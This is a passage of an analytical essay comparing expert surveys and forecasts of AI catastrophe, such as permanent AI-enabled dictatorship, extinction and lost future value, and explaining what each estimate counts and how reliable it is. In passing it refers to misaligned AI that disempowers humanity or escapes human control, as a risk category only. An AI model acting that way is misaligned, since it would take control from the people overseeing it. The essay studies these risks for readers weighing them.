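The 18% estimate includes outcomes much milder than a permanent dictatorship. "Authoritarian lock-in" counted as catastrophic, but so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion, roughly 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. Power centralization also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert who expected a few AI companies to overcharge their customers by more than $100 billion could have given it a high score without expecting anyone to seize power. Saeri and colleagues' scale puts lock-in alongside one million deaths, but they acknowledge that its severity may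 be closer to that of 100 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a narrower forecast, made in May and June 2026, of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. But if AI can match or surpass the best humans at most tasks by 2030, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies in the top ten would also have become authoritarian by 2040.

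This forecast has a deadline and can be settled with a published index, but the event is much less bad than lock-in. Two democracies could become authoritarian in 2038 and recover by 2045. The count of authoritarian states could also miss a lock-in, because it would not change if a state that is already authoritarian used AI to make its regime permanent.

The same panel estimated the chance that a catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale and a 15% chance of one from any cause. These forecasts are about deaths rather than lost value, so they would include a pandemic that terrorists created with AI, even if humanity fully recovered within a century, but exclude a permanent dictatorship that killed few people.

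In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%. The question did not specify whether rule by a human dictator counts as disempowerment, and respondents interpreted the term differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another asked how much control most people have over their own time even now.

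The organisers asked where the field should put its resources, but did not ask for a separate probability of human takeover. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from taking over with AI, while the average answer on preventing AI takeover leaned slightly towards less effort. They did not necessarily think a human takeover was more likely, because someone who considers AI takeover the greater danger might still put extra resources into a danger that fewer people work on. A critic said that the reading list for the meeting had included popular memos arguing for more work on human takeover. One of the organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

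Some individual researchers also take the danger seriously. The AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces coups as a risk that could be comparable in importance to misalignment, which is a judgement about harm as well as probability. In a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities, much as Carlsmith did, and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The blogger put the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at "maybe about 8%", three times as high. That 8% would include an engineered pandemic that killed everyone as well as a dictatorship.

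### How an AI catastrophe would happen

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 people working on AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. The survey went out in August 2020, and 75 people replied. Three of its five scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war between humans that would not have been a catastrophe without AI.

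The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. Even among researchers who specialised in AI risk, the typical respondent thought an AI catastrophe was as likely to happen in some other way as through one of those three scenarios.

The answers are shares of a total risk, so they do not alone give the probability of misuse. A 12% share for misuse comes to 2.4% for someone who puts the total risk at 20%, and 0.6% for someone who puts it at 5%. Misuse is also broader than bad rule by humans, because it would include a terrorist who used AI to kill everyone.

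The medians were similar, but individual respondents disagreed a great deal. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

### Lost value and "extremely bad" outcomes

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to be worth drastically less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 who answered gave a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%. For the same loss as a result of too little technical safety research, the median was 20% and the mean about 30%.

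Bensinger's question covers a broad range of outcomes, including a comfortable civilisation that wastes most of its prospects, but only if they result from AI not doing what the people deploying it want. It therefore excludes a dictator's regime whose AI obeys him. One respondent pointed out that the people deploying AI may have bad intentions, in which case the future could be better if the AI did not do what they wanted. Taking the question literally lowered this respondent's answer from 56% to 38%.

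Another respondent was unsure whether "drastically less" meant a wonderful future that might have been far better still or the destruction of the world. The respondent answered 20%, a compromise between a higher figure for the first meaning and a lower one for the second, so the answer mixes two definitions of existential catastrophe.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Nearly all of them answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among outcomes for humanity ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the latter. Most also answered one of three questions about human extinction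 or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are fairly close, so Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents who gave some probability to "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind. But the example of extinction may have kept them from thinking of other outcomes. Elsewhere in the survey, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. They could have been this concerned without expecting such regimes to be permanent.

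*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a much older survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which experts put the chance that human-level AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at 31%. This category is broader, because many outcomes that are bad on balance would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

### What each estimate counts

The table shows whether each estimate includes a permanent dictatorship run by people with obedient AI.

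| Estimate | Outcome | Probability | Does a permanent human dictatorship count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity has irreversibly ruined its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Yes, in a 15% group with other failures |
| Bentham's Bulldog | People use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment | About 8% | Probably, along with extinction |
| Saeri and colleagues | Power centralization causes catastrophic harm by 2030 | 18%, or 11% with mitigations | Yes, but so does a loss of $100 billion |
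| Forecasting Research Institute | Two more large democracies are authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | About 25% | Only if it replaces a democracy, and it need not last |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) | Unclear |
| Clarke and colleagues | Misuse was the cause, given that AI caused an existential catastrophe | 10% to 12.5% (median) | Yes, along with other misuse |
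| Bensinger, 2021 | The future is worth drastically less because AI does not do what its deployers want | 30% (median) | No |
| Grace and colleagues | Extremely bad long-run effects | 5% (median) | Yes, if the respondent thought of it |

None of these estimates covers only bad futures in which humans stay in control. Christiano's 15% comes closest, but it combines dictatorships with several other kinds of failure. Caplan's 5% is for a totalitarian world government, but not necessarily a permanent one.

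Forecasts and surveys offer even less evidence about vast suffering and wasted potential. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about harm to AI systems, but their scale of harm covered only people and human institutions. The experts found the question hard to interpret, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. Caviola and Saad's forecasts of digital minds' welfare extend only to ten years after the first such mind is created. For wasted potential, the main figure is MacAskill's own guess that if humanity survives, it will achieve between 5% and 10% of the possible value.

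### Subtracting one answer from another

It might seem possible to find the missing number by subtraction. If permanent disempowerment is always extremely bad, the probability of an extremely bad outcome should equal the probability of extinction or disempowerment plus the probability of everything else that is extremely bad, including permanent dictatorship. With the mean answers from the survey of AI researchers, "everything else" comes to

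9% − 16.2% = −7.2%.

The answers are inconsistent because together they imply a negative probability, even though many of the same people answered both questions. Some of them may have thought that disempowerment would not be extremely bad. The format may also have affected the answers, because dividing 100% among several outcomes leaves less for each one.

The answers about control have a similar problem. Human inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Yet respondents gave it a mean probability of 19.4%, compared with 16.2% for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, but each group had more than 600. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

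Researchers who specialise in AI risk were no more consistent. Another survey asked them for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, without limiting the cause to misaligned systems or neglected safety research. Because the question was broader than Bensinger's, the answers should have been higher, but they were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. One explanation its organisers considered was that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", despite a note telling them not to.

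Subtracting probabilities is safer when one person has divided up their own estimate, as Christiano did. The same is true of the entry in the Open Philanthropy essay contest, where subtracting 6% for loss of control from the 12% total leaves about 6% for everything else. But that remainder combines extinction through misuse with bad futures under human rule.

### How reliable are the numbers?

The people who answer these surveys are often unusually worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already, but the organisers had also slightly reworded the question, and AI had advanced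 for more than two years between the surveys.

The survey of AI researchers is much larger, but only 15% of those invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers also objected to how the questions were framed and to funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. According to Grace and colleagues, participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. The survey doesn't show whether studying the risk makes people more worried or worried people choose to study it.

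Small changes in how a question is presented can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers, but few people have practice estimating the chance of a permanent dystopia.

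Estimates also depend heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. With a threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the experts in the Delphi study gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. News reports often omit such distinctions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines "p(doom)", the popular name for these estimates, as the probability of "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario". Two people could quote the same p(doom) even if one counted only extinction and the other also counted a permanent dictatorship.

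The most direct estimates of misuse and lost value are also among the oldest. The answers on misuse date from August 2020 and Bensinger's from May 2021, and opinions about AI can change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' estimate of the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

Axios also states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Estimating the odds of permanent losses under human rule is harder in one respect, because nobody can check the answer afterwards. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. If a dictator with AI soldiers took power in 2035 and still ruled in 2050, people would not know whether the regime would last a million years.

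Forecasters can make part of the problem testable by splitting it in two. The chance of a permanent dictatorship is the chance that a dictatorship takes power, multiplied by the chance that it then lasts forever. A forecast of the first part could have a deadline and clear criteria, like the forecast about democracies in 2040. Success on that forecast would be little evidence that a forecaster can predict the second part, which depends on whether AI can remove the causes that ended past dictatorships.
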